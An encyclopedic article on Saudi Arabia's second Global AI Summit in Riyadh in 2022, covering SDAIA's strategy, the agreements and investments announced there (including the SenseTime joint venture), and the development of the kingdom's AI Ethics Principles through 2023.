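# The Second Global AI Summit in Riyadh, September 2022

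## The summit and its background

The second Global AI Summit was a conference on artificial intelligence held in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, from 13 to 15 September 2022. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the government agency that sets the country's data and AI policy, organised it at the King Abdulaziz International Conference Center under the theme "AI for the Good of Humanity". Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs SDAIA's board, was the summit's patron. Saudi bodies and foreign partners signed more than 40 agreements there, and Saudi Arabia presented draft ethics principles for AI systems. ICAIRE, an AI ethics centre in Riyadh that people often connect with the summit, was founded later, in 2023. It works under the auspices of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and its agreement with UNESCO dates from the third summit, in 2024.

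### SDAIA and the strategy of 2020

A royal decree created SDAIA on 30 August 2019. Three bodies work under the agency. The National Information Center keeps the government's data bank and analyses the data for decision-makers. The National Data Management Office writes data standards and regulations, and the National Center for Artificial Intelligence steers research and develops AI systems. SDAIA's *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) stresses that the agency reports directly to the top of the Saudi state, and calls this a rare degree of power for such a body. SDAIA promotes AI, builds it and writes rules for it, including the 2022 ethics principles, which cover the kind of system it develops.

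The strategy is the data and AI part of Vision 2030, Saudi Arabia's programme for making its economy less dependent on oil. Its best-known targets for 2030 are $20 billion of investment, 20,000 specialists and 300 startups. The press has often reported these imprecisely. The investment target is 75 billion riyals that SDAIA hopes to attract, not a government budget, with about 30 billion coming from abroad and 45 billion from public and private sources at home. Smith (2022), in *The Global AI Summit*, an analysis for the Euro-Gulf Information Centre, a think tank, combined two separate targets by describing a $20 billion pledge to establish the 300 startups. The 20,000 people are about 15,000 specialists, meaning graduates in the field, and 5,000 experts, who work on innovation. SDAIA also wants 40 percent of the workforce to have basic data and AI skills by 2030. When the 2022 summit opened,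 Sambidge (2022), in *Saudi Arabia taps into Hong Kong AI firm*, still gave the same three main targets.

The strategy's first objective is to make Saudi Arabia a global hub for data and AI, partly by holding a yearly summit in Riyadh. Ethics comes under the third objective, to enact "the most welcoming legislation" for data and AI businesses and talent. SDAIA argues there that an ethical framework benefits society and gives investors the stable rules they need, so Saudi Arabia's work on AI ethics had a commercial purpose as well as a moral one from the start.

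SDAIA launched the strategy at the first Global AI Summit, on 21 and 22 October 2020. The pandemic had moved that meeting online, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia to launch national strategy at AI summit* (2020) reported, and its theme was already "AI for the Good of Humanity". Saudi Arabia held the G20 presidency that year, and Arab News' *Saudi Arabia launches strategy to become global AI leader* (2020) lists the G20 Saudi Secretariat as co-organiser. SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, complained in his speech of "an overly negative debate on the risks and dangers" of AI. He wanted the summit to put international collaboration ahead of competition, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s $20bn bid to lead the world in artificial intelligence* (2020).

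### The OECD principles and the UNESCO Recommendation

By 2022 Saudi officials could point to two international texts on AI ethics. The older is the set of AI principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted in May 2019. SDAIA's *The 2022 Global AI Summit Begins* (2022) reports that Abdullah Alswaha, the minister of communications and information technology, opened the summit by crediting Saudi Arabia with having driven "global consensus" towards these principles during its G20 year. This overstates the Saudi role, because G20 leaders had already endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in June 2019, under Japan's presidency, the year before Saudi Arabia's. Alswaha summed up the principles as a demand for AI that is inclusive, human-centred, transparent, robust and accountable, and added, "We cannot afford for algorithms to be biased or sexist."

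The newer text is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 countries adopted in November 2021, ten months before the summit. It is not binding, so its effect depends on national documents such as the Saudi principles and on how officials apply them. Princess Haifa bint Abdulaziz Al Muqrin, the Saudi representative to UNESCO, told a session on women in AI that the kingdom had helped to formulate the Recommendation. Her remark appears in the closing report of the state-run Saudi Press Agency, which Saudi Gazette published in English as *AI Global Summit concludes in Riyadh with over 10,000 participants* (2022).

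### Programme and speakers

The organisers divided the programme into three strands, each likened to a media player button. "AI Now" (play) offered practical tools through keynotes, workshops and demonstrations. "AI Next" (fast forward) covered people and projects that might use AI on large problems. "AI Never" (stop) was for debate on ethics, responsible use and when to stop. The event's factsheet, Global AI Summit (2022), applied the strands to eight fields: smart cities, healthcare, energy, transportation, culture, the environment, economic mobility and "human capability development", which roughly means education and training.

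The speaker list included Saudi officials, heads of state-owned companies and foreign specialists. SDAIA's *The Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Announces Program for 2nd Global AI Summit* (2022) listed Amin Nasser, the head of the oil company Aramco, and Nadhmi Al-Nasr, the head of NEOM, a new urban region that the state is building in the north-west. Speakers from abroad included Fengchun Miao, UNESCO's chief of technology and AI, and Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics and presided over AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. Roya Mahboob, the founder of the Digital Citizen Fund, was also on the list. The researchers included Sebastian Thrun, then chief executive of the aircraft company Kitty Hawk, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks who directs the AI initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST). Schmidhuber gave an address on the first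 morning, according to the university's news page.

Ministers and company heads spoke largely about industry. Nasser argued that AI should complement people, not replace them, and that companies' first task was to find the best mix of human and machine abilities. He also ranked cyberattacks among the biggest threats to Aramco, level with natural disasters and physical attacks, and added that AI helps to stop some of them. Al Arabiya's *Global summit on artificial intelligence kicks off in Riyadh* (2022) reports both points. The minister of industry, Bandar Alkhorayef, expected AI to make factories and mines more reliable and safer for their workers. Alghamdi spoke of vertical farms with more than 400 times the output of conventional ones, of AI that cuts carbon emissions by 40 percent, and of AI that predicts cancer better than people do. Ahmed's *Global summit on artificial intelligence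 begins in Riyadh* (2022) quotes these figures but cites no study to support them. It also lists Aramco among the summit's main sponsors.

NEOM featured heavily on the opening day. Its best-known project was The Line, a planned city where residents would have everything they need within a five-minute walk and AI would run the services. Alswaha presented it as the first "cognitive city" and, according to Ahmed's report, as a gift from the crown prince to humanity. Al-Nasr called AI the "beating heart" of NEOM. Alswaha also cited The Line as one of the best examples of AI already in use, although the city was still a plan in September 2022.

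The record contains less about ethics than the "AI Never" strand would suggest. The Saudi Press Agency's closing report covers all three days and dozens of sessions and launches. It mentions the ethics principles, but no use of AI that any speaker proposed to rule out. It also describes a talk by the director of public security, Lieutenant-General Mohammed Al-Basami, on algorithms that the interior ministry and SDAIA were developing for the Grand Mosque in Mecca and the Prophet's Mosque in Medina. The ministry's side of that partnership is the security force for the pilgrimages. Saudi Gazette presents the work as a better service for visitors and reports no discussion of its limits. Speakers may have debated what to rule out in sessions that the agency did not cover.

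### Official figures and where they come from

Attendance figures for the summit range from 3,000 to 15,000. The factsheet gave a planned attendance of more than 3,000, including more than 100 speakers. Arab News' *Saudi Arabian Airlines named partner & official carrier of Global AI Summit* also gave a figure of more than 3,000 visitors, with 200 speakers who work on policy in 70 countries. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Brings Together Policy Makers, Major AI Investors* (2022) gave a figure of more than 10,000 before the summit opened. Saudi Press Agency's *Under patronage of HRH Crown Prince, 2nd Global AI Summit Kicks off* (2022) reported the same number on the first day, with speakers from 90 countries. Two days later, the agency's closing report put attendance at "about 10,000". A figure published before the event is more likely to be a forecast or a registration total than a count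 of attendees.

*The Global AI Summit Wraps Up in Riyadh* (2022), published by the organiser, SDAIA, gives the highest attendance figure. It reports more than 15,000 participants, half as many again as the state news agency, but does not explain how SDAIA counted them. SDAIA also ran a livestream, and online viewers might account for the difference, but that is a guess. As a rough estimate of the summit's size, 10,000 is safer because there is at least some agreement on it.

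The other totals conflict less. The closing report lists more than 220 speakers in more than 100 sessions, which is compatible with the release's "200+" speakers. Both list more than 40 agreements, and the closing report also lists ten initiatives. On the opening day, Al Arabiya relayed the Saudi Press Agency's announcement that participants would sign more than 40 agreements and launch eight initiatives. The parties had evidently settled most of the agreements before the summit.

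Nearly all of these accounts come from SDAIA or state media. Saudi Gazette printed the Saudi Press Agency's text, the Vision 2030 website reposted the agency's opening report, and KAUST is a Saudi university writing about its own staff. SDAIA issued its releases through PR Newswire, a paid distribution service. A notice at the end of the closing release identifies the distributor as Edelman, an American public relations firm acting for Veyron Company, Ltd., a representative of SDAIA, and refers readers to the US Department of Justice for more information.

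That wording comes from the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. Anyone who does publicity work in the United States for a foreign government must register, as the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain, and label the material conspicuously. The statute, as published by FindLaw, makes it unlawful to send out such material without the label. The label shows that the 15,000 figure was released as publicity for a government client, but it is not evidence that the release is false.

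Smith's analysis, published two weeks after the summit, is one of the few pieces that look beyond the announcements, although it too cites a press release for the event itself. It compares Saudi ambitions with the country's position in the Global AI Index, a ranking of 62 countries by the news company Tortoise. Saudi Arabia came first for its operating environment and third for government strategy, but only 26th overall, mainly because it lacked people able to provide AI solutions. Smith recommended more investment in education and research, more transparent regulation and a review of the quotas that require firms to employ Saudi citizens. On this evidence, the country's weak point in 2022 was the shortage that the strategy's target of 20,000 specialists was meant to fix, and a conference could do little to reduce it.

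### The summit in its series

SDAIA planned the summit as an annual event, but it has taken place every two years. Saudi Gazette (2022) reports that the online 2020 edition had more than 200 experts and decision-makers over two days and an audience of more than 13,000. For the third edition, called GAIN and held in September 2024, SDAIA's *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action* (2024) reports more than 30,000 delegates, 450 speakers from 100 countries, and over 80 agreements and usually non-binding memoranda of understanding. That is about twice the 2022 total of agreements and two to three times the attendance, depending on which 2022 attendance figure one accepts.

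The same release describes the growth since 2020 as exponential. SDAIA's own numbers do not match this description well, because the second summit drew about as many people as the first, and attendance jumped only with the third. Even this comparison is rough, because the summit moved from online to in person. The programme changed less than the scale. The 2024 edition reused "Now, Next, Never", this time as its overall theme, according to SDAIA's *Global AI Summit (GAIN) announces headline speakers* (2024).

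No fourth edition has taken place as of December 2026. SDAIA first scheduled it for 15 to 17 September 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s AI authority announces details of 2026 GAIN summit* (2025). On 6 August 2026, less than six weeks before the opening, SDAIA postponed it to 7 to 9 September 2027. The agency said the summit's international partners had asked for more time to consult on the programme because AI was developing so fast, according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026). In the week first planned for the summit, SDAIA hosted UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Riyadh, which ran from 14 to 17 September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026).

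## Agreements and investments announced at the summit

The agreements signed in Riyadh ranged from an already funded joint venture to statements that two organisations hoped to work together. Two had large published budgets, with 776 million riyals for a venture with the Chinese AI company SenseTime and $250 million for an AI programme at Aramco. Most of the others were memoranda of understanding or set up joint programmes without a published budget.

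### The SenseTime joint venture

On the opening day, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI) announced that it was investing 776 million riyals in SenseTime MEA, a joint venture based in Riyadh. SCAI had opened in January 2022 and belonged to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. SenseTime is based in Hong Kong and is best known for software that recognises faces and objects in images. SCAI (2022) said the venture would work on smart cities, business intelligence, healthcare and education. It also promised an advanced AI laboratory where young Saudi data scientists would learn from SenseTime's specialists.

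The investment was worth 776 million riyals, or about $207 million at the fixed rate of 3.75 riyals to the dollar. Arab News' *Saudi PIF’s SCAI to invest $776m to boost AI in Kingdom* (2022) gave the figure in dollars instead of riyals, making the deal look almost four times as large as it was.

Reports also differed on whether the venture was new. The closing report in Saudi Gazette described an agreement to establish a new company, but Liao (2022), in *Chinese AI Giant SenseTime Partners With Saudi Arabia’s SCAI*, wrote that SenseTime and PIF had formed the venture at the end of 2021. SenseTime's annual report for 2022 supports Liao's account, disclosing that a subsidiary had signed a joint venture agreement with a Saudi sovereign wealth fund on 22 September 2021, almost a year before the summit. The fund agreed to pay $155 million first and another $52 million once certain conditions were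 met. It had paid the $155 million by the end of 2021 and paid nothing more in 2022.

The accounts do not name PIF, SCAI or SenseTime MEA, but this is almost certainly the same deal. The two payments total $207 million (776 million riyals). Three quarters of the "investment" that SCAI announced in September 2022 had therefore reached the venture the year before. SCAI had not yet opened, so PIF probably made the payment itself. The Riyadh business started in 2022, which may be why later accounts date the venture from that year.

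The terms gave the Saudi side considerable protection. SenseTime's subsidiary took 51 ordinary shares, and the fund took 49 preferred shares that it can convert into ordinary ones. If the venture has not gone public or found a buyer within seven years of the deal's closing, the fund can make SenseTime's subsidiary buy it out, with a preferential dividend of 8 percent. The seven years end in late 2028 if the deal closed when the fund paid, in late 2021. Biometric Update's *SenseTime wins deals in Saudi Arabia in return for investment*, relaying Financial Times reporting, describes the buyout as mandatory, but according to the accounts it happens only if the fund chooses it. SenseTime records the fund's shares as a liability because it may have to repay the money, which gives the investment some features of a loan.

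SenseTime also had a commercial reason to accept a Saudi partner. According to Biometric Update, Chinese technology companies were investing in Saudi firms, often through joint ventures, to qualify for contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A venture capitalist told the Financial Times that Chinese firms were more willing than American and European ones to hand over intellectual property, which SCAI said it wanted from the laboratory.

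SenseTime MEA is still in business. By February 2024, SenseTime had won a contract with NEOM, and the venture had signed a memorandum with Mawhiba, a Saudi education programme, for online AI training. SenseTime also signed a memorandum with KAFD, Riyadh's financial district, and a letter of intent with the events company Sela, Xinhua Silk Road reported. On 11 November 2025, SenseTime MEA agreed with King Saud University in Riyadh to open a joint AI innovation centre for teaching and research, according to Middle East AI News' *King Saud University, SenseTime MEA launch AI innovation centre* (2025). The venture is building a cluster of graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, to provide computing power to the centre and paying customers.

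The university centre resembles the laboratory promised in 2022, but SenseTime presented it as a new project and did not link it to that promise. No evidence has been found that the original laboratory opened. The number of skilled jobs the venture has created for Saudis is also unknown.

### US restrictions on SenseTime

SenseTime was already under two sets of US restrictions when SCAI announced the deal. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, which stops exporters from selling it American technology without a licence. The department linked SenseTime to the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. In December 2021 the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in the company, alleging that a subsidiary had developed facial recognition programs that could determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on identifying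 Uyghurs. SenseTime rejected the accusations as unfounded and said it had been caught in a geopolitical dispute.

The Treasury acted while SenseTime was selling shares to the public in Hong Kong. In August 2021, Fortune (2021) had reported that American allegations of ties to state security agencies were holding back share sales by Chinese AI companies. After the Treasury's decision, SenseTime delayed its sale, as GlobalCapital's *SenseTime delays HK IPO after US treasury blacklisting* reported, and promised to refund retail investors. It reopened the sale later that month, hoping to raise up to $767 million, according to Fortune (2021). The Saudi fund's first payment, made by the end of that year, was about a fifth of that amount.

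Neither restriction prevented the Saudi investment, because one applies to American investors and the other to exports of American technology. The export rules could matter more for the new cluster, depending on which company in the group buys the chips and where they come from. SenseTime did not name the chip manufacturer when it announced the King Saud University agreement.

The surveillance concerns are relevant to the venture because smart cities are one of its main fields. SenseTime's city software, SenseFoundry, was in use in 162 cities at the end of 2022, four of them outside China. In its annual report, the company cited its own ethics rules, under which AI should be "people centric, controllable and sustainable", and a review system covering design, development and deployment. SCAI's announcement did not mention the American allegations or any limits on how Saudi cities might use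 the technology. A smart-city system can manage traffic without identifying anyone, so working on smart cities does not in itself show that the venture sells surveillance. However, outsiders cannot easily check whether it does without published contracts.

### From SCAI to HUMAIN

SCAI no longer operates as a separate company and has announced on its website that it is now part of HUMAIN (SCAI, 2025). PIF launched HUMAIN in May 2025 to provide data centres, cloud services and Arabic language models, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia Launches New AI Firm Ahead of Trump’s Visit* (2025). SCAI's stake in SenseTime MEA may also have moved to HUMAIN, although SenseTime still describes the venture only as a partnership with PIF.

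HUMAIN works on a much larger scale, and its best-known partners are American. They include the chipmaker Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, according to Fortune (2026). In February 2026 HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI, more than 14 times the amount announced for SenseTime MEA. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, called the investment "a home run" in an interview for Semafor's *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year* and was planning a venture capital fund that might exceed $10 billion.

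By September 2026 HUMAIN was also looking for outside money, because PIF wants its companies to rely on it less. Amin aims to list HUMAIN's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. SCAI's absorption led to more Saudi spending on AI, but little of that spending can be traced to the agreements SCAI signed in 2022.

### Aramco's Global AI Corridor

Amin Nasser, Aramco's chief executive, launched the "Aramco Global AI Corridor" programme in his keynote on the first day. Arab News' *Saudi Aramco launches ‘Global AI Corridor’ to boost local ecosystem* (2022) lists its four parts as an "AI Delivery Factory", an academy, a "venturing studio" and research laboratories. Nasser wanted the programme to develop and sell complex AI systems, train Saudis and support Saudi startups.

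Arab News' *Saudi Aramco inks $250m deal with US-based Beyond Limits* (2022) explains that the $250 million often quoted as the corridor's budget is the value of an agreement between Aramco and Beyond Limits, an AI company in California. AJ Abdallat, the head of Beyond Limits, told Al Arabiya television that the deal would run for five years and link Riyadh with California. The deal included a centre for work on energy and climate change, according to a Reuters report by Wagdy. None of this coverage explains how much each company would pay or whether the $250 million covers all four parts of the corridor. Fast Company Middle East described the programme at the time as in the early stages of development.

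Information about the corridor after its launch is hard to find. Aramco ExPats' *Aramco Launches AI Corridor at Global AI Summit* describes plans for a centre of excellence to help run the corridor's programmes, but no figures for spending, graduates or startups have been found. If the five-year deal began at the summit, it would end in September 2027, so it may still be running.

Meanwhile, PIF and the oil company Aramco signed a non-binding outline under which Aramco would contribute its AI assets to HUMAIN in return for a large minority stake. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* lists the subsidiary Aramco Digital and a data centre with 19,000 chips from the American company Groq among these assets. By September 2026, Semafor was describing HUMAIN as controlled by PIF and Aramco. It is unclear whether the corridor has also become part of HUMAIN.

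### Joint centres and programmes

SDAIA and the Ministry of Energy run a joint centre for AI in energy, which signed two agreements with somewhat different aims at the summit. It agreed with IBM to speed up the "circular carbon economy", an approach that tries to capture and reuse carbon emissions as well as reduce them. Carrington (2022), in *SCAI invests in $207 SenseTime JV; Aramco's $250m Global AI Corridor*, reports that the first project was to detect and map emissions across the country. The centre also signed a memorandum with Halliburton, an American oilfield services company, to develop AI for oil and gas in Saudi Arabia and abroad.

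Google Cloud took part in two programmes. In one, it joined SDAIA, the environment ministry and the company Climate Engine to analyse satellite and other Earth observations with AI. Saudi Gazette connected this work with the national ambitions of cutting carbon emissions by more than 278 million tonnes a year and planting 10 billion trees, both by 2030. An observation programme can help measure progress towards these ambitions, but most of the work needed to achieve them would have to happen outside it.

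SDAIA also announced three centres with other Saudi institutions. One covers the environment, water and agriculture. Another, run with the Ministry of Health, covers medical AI, and SDAIA and the ministry also showed a prototype for detecting breast cancer. The third is a centre of excellence at the university KAUST. KAUST's president, Tony Chan, said the centre would concentrate on teaching AI to a new generation of Saudis, and spoke of "enormous demand" for courses, according to Saudi Gazette's *KAUST, SDAIA announce Center of Excellence in Data Science and AI* (2022). The centre built on AI workshops that SDAIA and KAUST were already running, and addressed the shortage of specialists that Smith described.

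SauTech, a speech-to-text system whose name Saudi Gazette translates as "Your Voice", was further along than most of what was announced. SDAIA's National Center for Artificial Intelligence had developed it with SCAI, and they presented it as a finished product.

Press coverage of the energy agreements, the earth observation programme, the three centres and SauTech dates from the week of the summit, so it cannot show what the partners delivered afterwards. It also contains no budgets or deadlines.

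On the last day, SDAIA and Google Cloud promised to train more than 25,000 women in emerging markets over five years through Elevate, Google Cloud's other programme. Saudi Gazette described a free four-month course for students and graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The course would provide mentors from both organisations and prepare participants to work as data engineers, machine learning engineers, cloud architects or cloud business specialists.

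Elevate's first phase opened in May 2023, nearly eight months after the announcement, and was due to run until 30 August, according to Arab News' *Saudi program to train women from 28 countries in data, AI* (2023). That August, Arab News reported that 1,000 women from 29 countries were training remotely. By then SDAIA had added a track for women without a technical background. The next year Elevate was a champion in the WSIS Prizes, an international contest for digital projects. Its entry in ITU's *Elevate* still listed 1,000 women trained, but from 28 countries.

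That is 4 percent of the target of 25,000 women in five years, which requires SDAIA to train an average of 5,000 a year. The first phase was well behind that pace, as pilots often are. No later total has been found. ICAIRE has since taken a role in the programme. The five years end in September 2027 if they began with the announcement, or in 2028 if they began with the first class.

### Intergovernmental commitments

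The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for information and communication technologies, signed the agreement that had the clearest published result. Under it, ITU would develop "Global AI Readiness Frameworks" and SDAIA would help pay for them. The frameworks were meant to show governments how well prepared they were to use AI, where they had gaps and what they could learn from other countries. In its 2022 announcement, ITU promised separate frameworks for different fields, such as health and smart mobility.

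ITU published a preliminary analysis in May 2024. SDAIA and ITU then launched version 1.0 at the third Global AI Summit that September, almost exactly two years after signing. ITU's *Are you AI ready?* (2024) traces the work back to the 2022 agreement and sets out six factors that make a country ready for AI:

- open data
- access to research
- infrastructure and the ability to deploy systems
- standards that help people trust AI systems and help the systems work together
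- a community of developers built on open-source software
- "sandboxes", or controlled trials in which developers can collect data and test models

The researchers studied real AI projects and asked what had made them possible, according to CADE's *ITU releases second edition of AI readiness assessment framework* (2026). This ties the factors to practical experience, but the result depends on which projects people submit.

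The framework remains unfinished. ITU's *AI Ready* (2024) is subtitled "Analysis Towards a Standardized Readiness Framework", and ITU's *AI Ready* (2026), published in January 2026, is an interim report for version 2.0. According to a notice in the later report, its findings do not necessarily reflect the views of ITU or its members. Governments can use the framework as guidance, but they have not agreed on it as a standard. SDAIA and ITU did deliver a general framework, while no comparable result can be shown for most of the summit's other agreements.

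The Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO), an intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, adopted the Riyadh AI Call for Action Declaration after a ministerial meeting at the summit. All 11 members signed: Bahrain, Cyprus, Djibouti, Jordan, Kuwait, Morocco, Nigeria, Oman, Pakistan, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. The announcement by the Digital Cooperation Organization (2022) lists seven "pillars": closing the digital divide, empowering underprivileged communities, promoting digital development, ensuring fairness, driving innovation, using AI against climate change and cooperating internationally.

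Most of the pillars are about spreading the benefits of AI. Fairness and non-discrimination is the only one whose title refers directly to a harm AI can cause. The members also promised to adopt comprehensive ethical guidelines for AI, teach AI literacy and find ways of using AI to advance human rights.

The DCO's announcement describes what members "will push to" do. It mentions no deadlines, funding or checks on progress, and does not describe the declaration as legally binding. The declaration is therefore best read as a political statement whose effect depended on what each government chose to do next. The announcement cannot show whether any of the 11 members changed a law or a budget because of the declaration.

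On the second day, Saudi Arabia, represented by SDAIA, joined the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership, in which governments and companies help developing countries use digital technology. Saudi Gazette reported that the kingdom would support work on data and digital tools and share its experience. Neither that report nor SDAIA's closing release gives the size of any Saudi contribution. The results of the membership have not been traced.

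### Memoranda of understanding

Many of the smaller agreements were between Saudi state bodies or state-owned companies. SCAI signed a memorandum with Tahakom, a technology and security company, to develop supercomputing for AI. It also agreed with Lean, which provides healthcare management systems, to explore AI for Saudi hospitals and clinics. The national airline, Saudia, signed a memorandum with SDAIA and SCAI on data projects and customer service. Carrington's digest of the week covers these three agreements. The King Abdulaziz City for Science and Technology, the national research agency, signed a research agreement with Qassim University, and the Saudi Electronic University signed a memorandum with a digital health centre at the Ministry of Health.

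The EDM Council, an international association for data management, was one of the few foreign partners in this group. It agreed to help SDAIA's National Data Management Office improve data literacy and the handling of government data. As with the other memoranda, the 2022 coverage reports the parties' aims but no sum of money.

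## The AI Ethics Principles, from the 2022 draft to 2026

At the summit, SDAIA presented a draft of its AI Ethics Principles. It had opened the draft for public comment on 17 August 2022, with a deadline of 1 September, according to DataGuidance's *SDAIA announces public consultation on principles of ethics for AI* (2022). On 14 September, the summit's second day, Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022) still described them as open for consultation. Either SDAIA had extended the deadline or the consultation publicised at the summit had closed almost two weeks before.

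Some accounts describe a launch instead. Al Jundi's headline is *Saudi Arabia launches AI Ethics Principles*, but its first sentence specifies that the launch was for public consultation. Xinhua's *بدء أعمال منتدى اليونسكو العالمي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرياض* (2026) reported that Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, told a UNESCO forum in September 2026 that the kingdom had launched the principles in 2022. SDAIA issued the final text in September 2023, a year after the summit.

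### From the draft to the final version

Both versions contain the same seven principles. *Final Version of Artificial Intelligence Principles Approved*, Jain's article for the legal publisher Lexis Middle East, lists what SDAIA added in 2023. The main additions were four categories of risk, an optional register of organisations that follow the principles, and "motivational badges" to reward them. SDAIA also added more methods of protecting data and a reference to ISO 23894, an international standard on managing AI risks.

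SDAIA also removed an exception from the draft. According to GCC BDI's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0*, developers could build a system that did not comply if they showed good cause and the system served public health, protected lives or protected the "vital interests of the Kingdom". DataGuidance describes a simpler exclusion for AI that maintains public health and safety. Removing the exception made the principles stricter on paper, particularly for the state, which could have described many security projects as vital interests.

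The Principles have one final edition, but it has two version numbers. The cover of SDAIA's Arabic text, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), reads "first version". GCC BDI and Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* call it "2.0", and GCC BDI counts the 2022 draft as Version 1.0. The law firm White & Case, in JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker*, still called the September 2023 text a draft in 2024, but Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law* correctly describes it as final.

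### The seven principles

SDAIA words many of the duties in the final text as obligations, although it attaches no penalties to them.

The fairness principle requires developers to look for bias in both the data and the algorithm, and to remove or reduce it. They have to work out whom the system could harm and which groups the data leave out. They then choose a way to measure fairness and decide in advance what result would count as unfair. Developers should keep sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, religion or health, out of the model unless the system cannot work without them. If they need such data, they have to justify using them.

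Under the privacy and security principle, developers may use only the personal data that the system needs. They must follow the Personal Data Protection Law, assess the effects on privacy before processing personal data, and protect the system against cyberattacks. A system that profiles people or groups must either have the approval of the organisation's own chief data officer or follow a code of conduct from the sector's regulator.

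The humanity principle covers human rights, cultural values and people's freedom to choose. Developers should not build systems that deceive or manipulate users. They also have to plan how the system will respect both human rights and Saudi Arabia's social and cultural values. SDAIA gives no rule for cases where the two conflict.

The principle of social and environmental benefits is the vaguest. Developers should consider possible harm to society and the environment when designing a system, and its operators should keep assessing its effects. SDAIA sets no measurable limit, for instance on energy use.

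Under the reliability and safety principle, a system should work as its designers intended, including in situations they did not expect. SDAIA gives the example of a self-driving car that endangers people because it does not recognise them as living beings. A human must oversee any system that makes irreversible or life-and-death decisions. SDAIA also writes under this principle that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring, which usually means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits.

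For transparency and explainability, developers have to make decisions traceable and explain them in terms that the people affected can understand. Those people should be able to ask for more information and make a complaint. An organisation that buys a system should check before paying that it can get the documentation. SDAIA accepts that making a system easier to explain can reduce its performance, and advises organisations to weigh the drawbacks against the benefits.

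Under the accountability and responsibility principle, designers, developers, operators and assessors are all ethically responsible for harmful decisions. People affected by a system should be able to find out who is responsible and contact them. Developers must also let authorised users step in when something goes wrong.

### Duties at each stage

SDAIA divides an AI system's life cycle into four stages and sets duties for these stages under each principle. The table gives examples for three of the seven principles.

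| Stage | Fairness | Privacy and security | Accountability and responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | Identify who could be harmed and set a limit for unfair results | Plan data protection and assess the effects on privacy | Assign responsibility and plan for human intervention |
| Data preparation | Check that the data do not systematically leave out any group | Restrict access, classify the data and back them up | Approve the data before development and document the checks |
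| Building and measuring performance | Test the model against the limit and explain any failure | Check that the system does not reveal personal data | Make technical staff answerable for their choices and approve the model before use |
| Deployment and monitoring | Measure the effects on different groups and check whether the model needs changing | Keep reviewing privacy and security | Monitor decisions and produce regular performance reports |

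An appendix turns these duties into a checklist of 75 questions: 28 on planning, 14 on data, 13 on building and 20 on deployment. One question is whether chatbot users know they are dealing with a machine, and another is whether people can get compensation for harm.

### The four risk categories

The 2023 text also sets duties according to how much harm a system could do:

- Little or no risk: SDAIA imposes no restrictions but recommends following the principles. Its example is a spam filter.
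- Limited risk: the principles apply. SDAIA's examples are software tools related to jobs, development and performance.
- High risk: systems that seriously threaten fundamental human rights need assessments before and after a conformity check, which tests whether a system meets set requirements. They also have to follow the principles and any relevant laws.
- Unacceptable risk: SDAIA does not allow systems that pose an unacceptable danger to people's safety, livelihoods or rights. It names social scoring, the exploitation of children, and distorting people's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

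Jain writes that systems in the lowest category escape restrictions only if they comply with the principles, but the Arabic text merely recommends compliance.

Detail matters most for the high-risk category, but SDAIA does not list the systems that belong there, name anyone to carry out the assessments, or explain what a system must do to pass. SDAIA also leaves mass surveillance out of its examples of unacceptable risk, despite advising against it elsewhere in the text.

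### An illustration: the breast cancer prototype

The breast cancer detection programme that SDAIA and the Ministry of Health showed at the summit can illustrate the categories. The classification below is not SDAIA's own assessment.

The ministry hoped that the programme would reduce errors and allow doctors to screen more people, according to Zawya's *AI-powered early breast cancer detection program launched*. Mohammed Abdulali, the assistant minister of health, said specialists had a 20 percent chance of misdiagnosing such cases. He also said that Saudi Arabia had registered about 4,000 new breast cancer cases in 2020 and that doctors found at least 55 percent of cases late, according to Saudi Gazette's *AI would increase the accuracy of breast cancer diagnosis* (2022). These figures explain why the ministry wanted the tool, but neither report gives its accuracy.

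SDAIA's draft principles might not have applied in full to the prototype when SDAIA presented it, because of the exception for public health. Under the final version, the prototype probably belongs in the high-risk category, because a patient could die if it misses a tumour and because it handles health data, which SDAIA classes as sensitive. One could argue for the limited-risk category if a doctor examines every scan independently and uses the software only as a second opinion. That argument would be weaker if doctors came to rely on the software and looked less carefully at scans it had marked as clear.

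As a high-risk system, the prototype would need the two assessments and would have to comply with data protection law. To meet the fairness principle, the developers could compare how often the prototype misses cancer in women of different ages and backgrounds, because overall accuracy could be good even if results for a small group were poor. They would have to set an acceptable difference before building the model and check it again in hospitals. They would also have to justify using health data, which is easy here because a cancer detector cannot work without it.

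The reliability and safety principle would require a doctor to oversee decisions that could affect a patient's survival. The team would also need to test the programme in unfamiliar conditions, for example on images from a scanner whose data was not used in training. The transparency principle would require the hospital to tell patients that it used AI and let them ask how the system reached its result.

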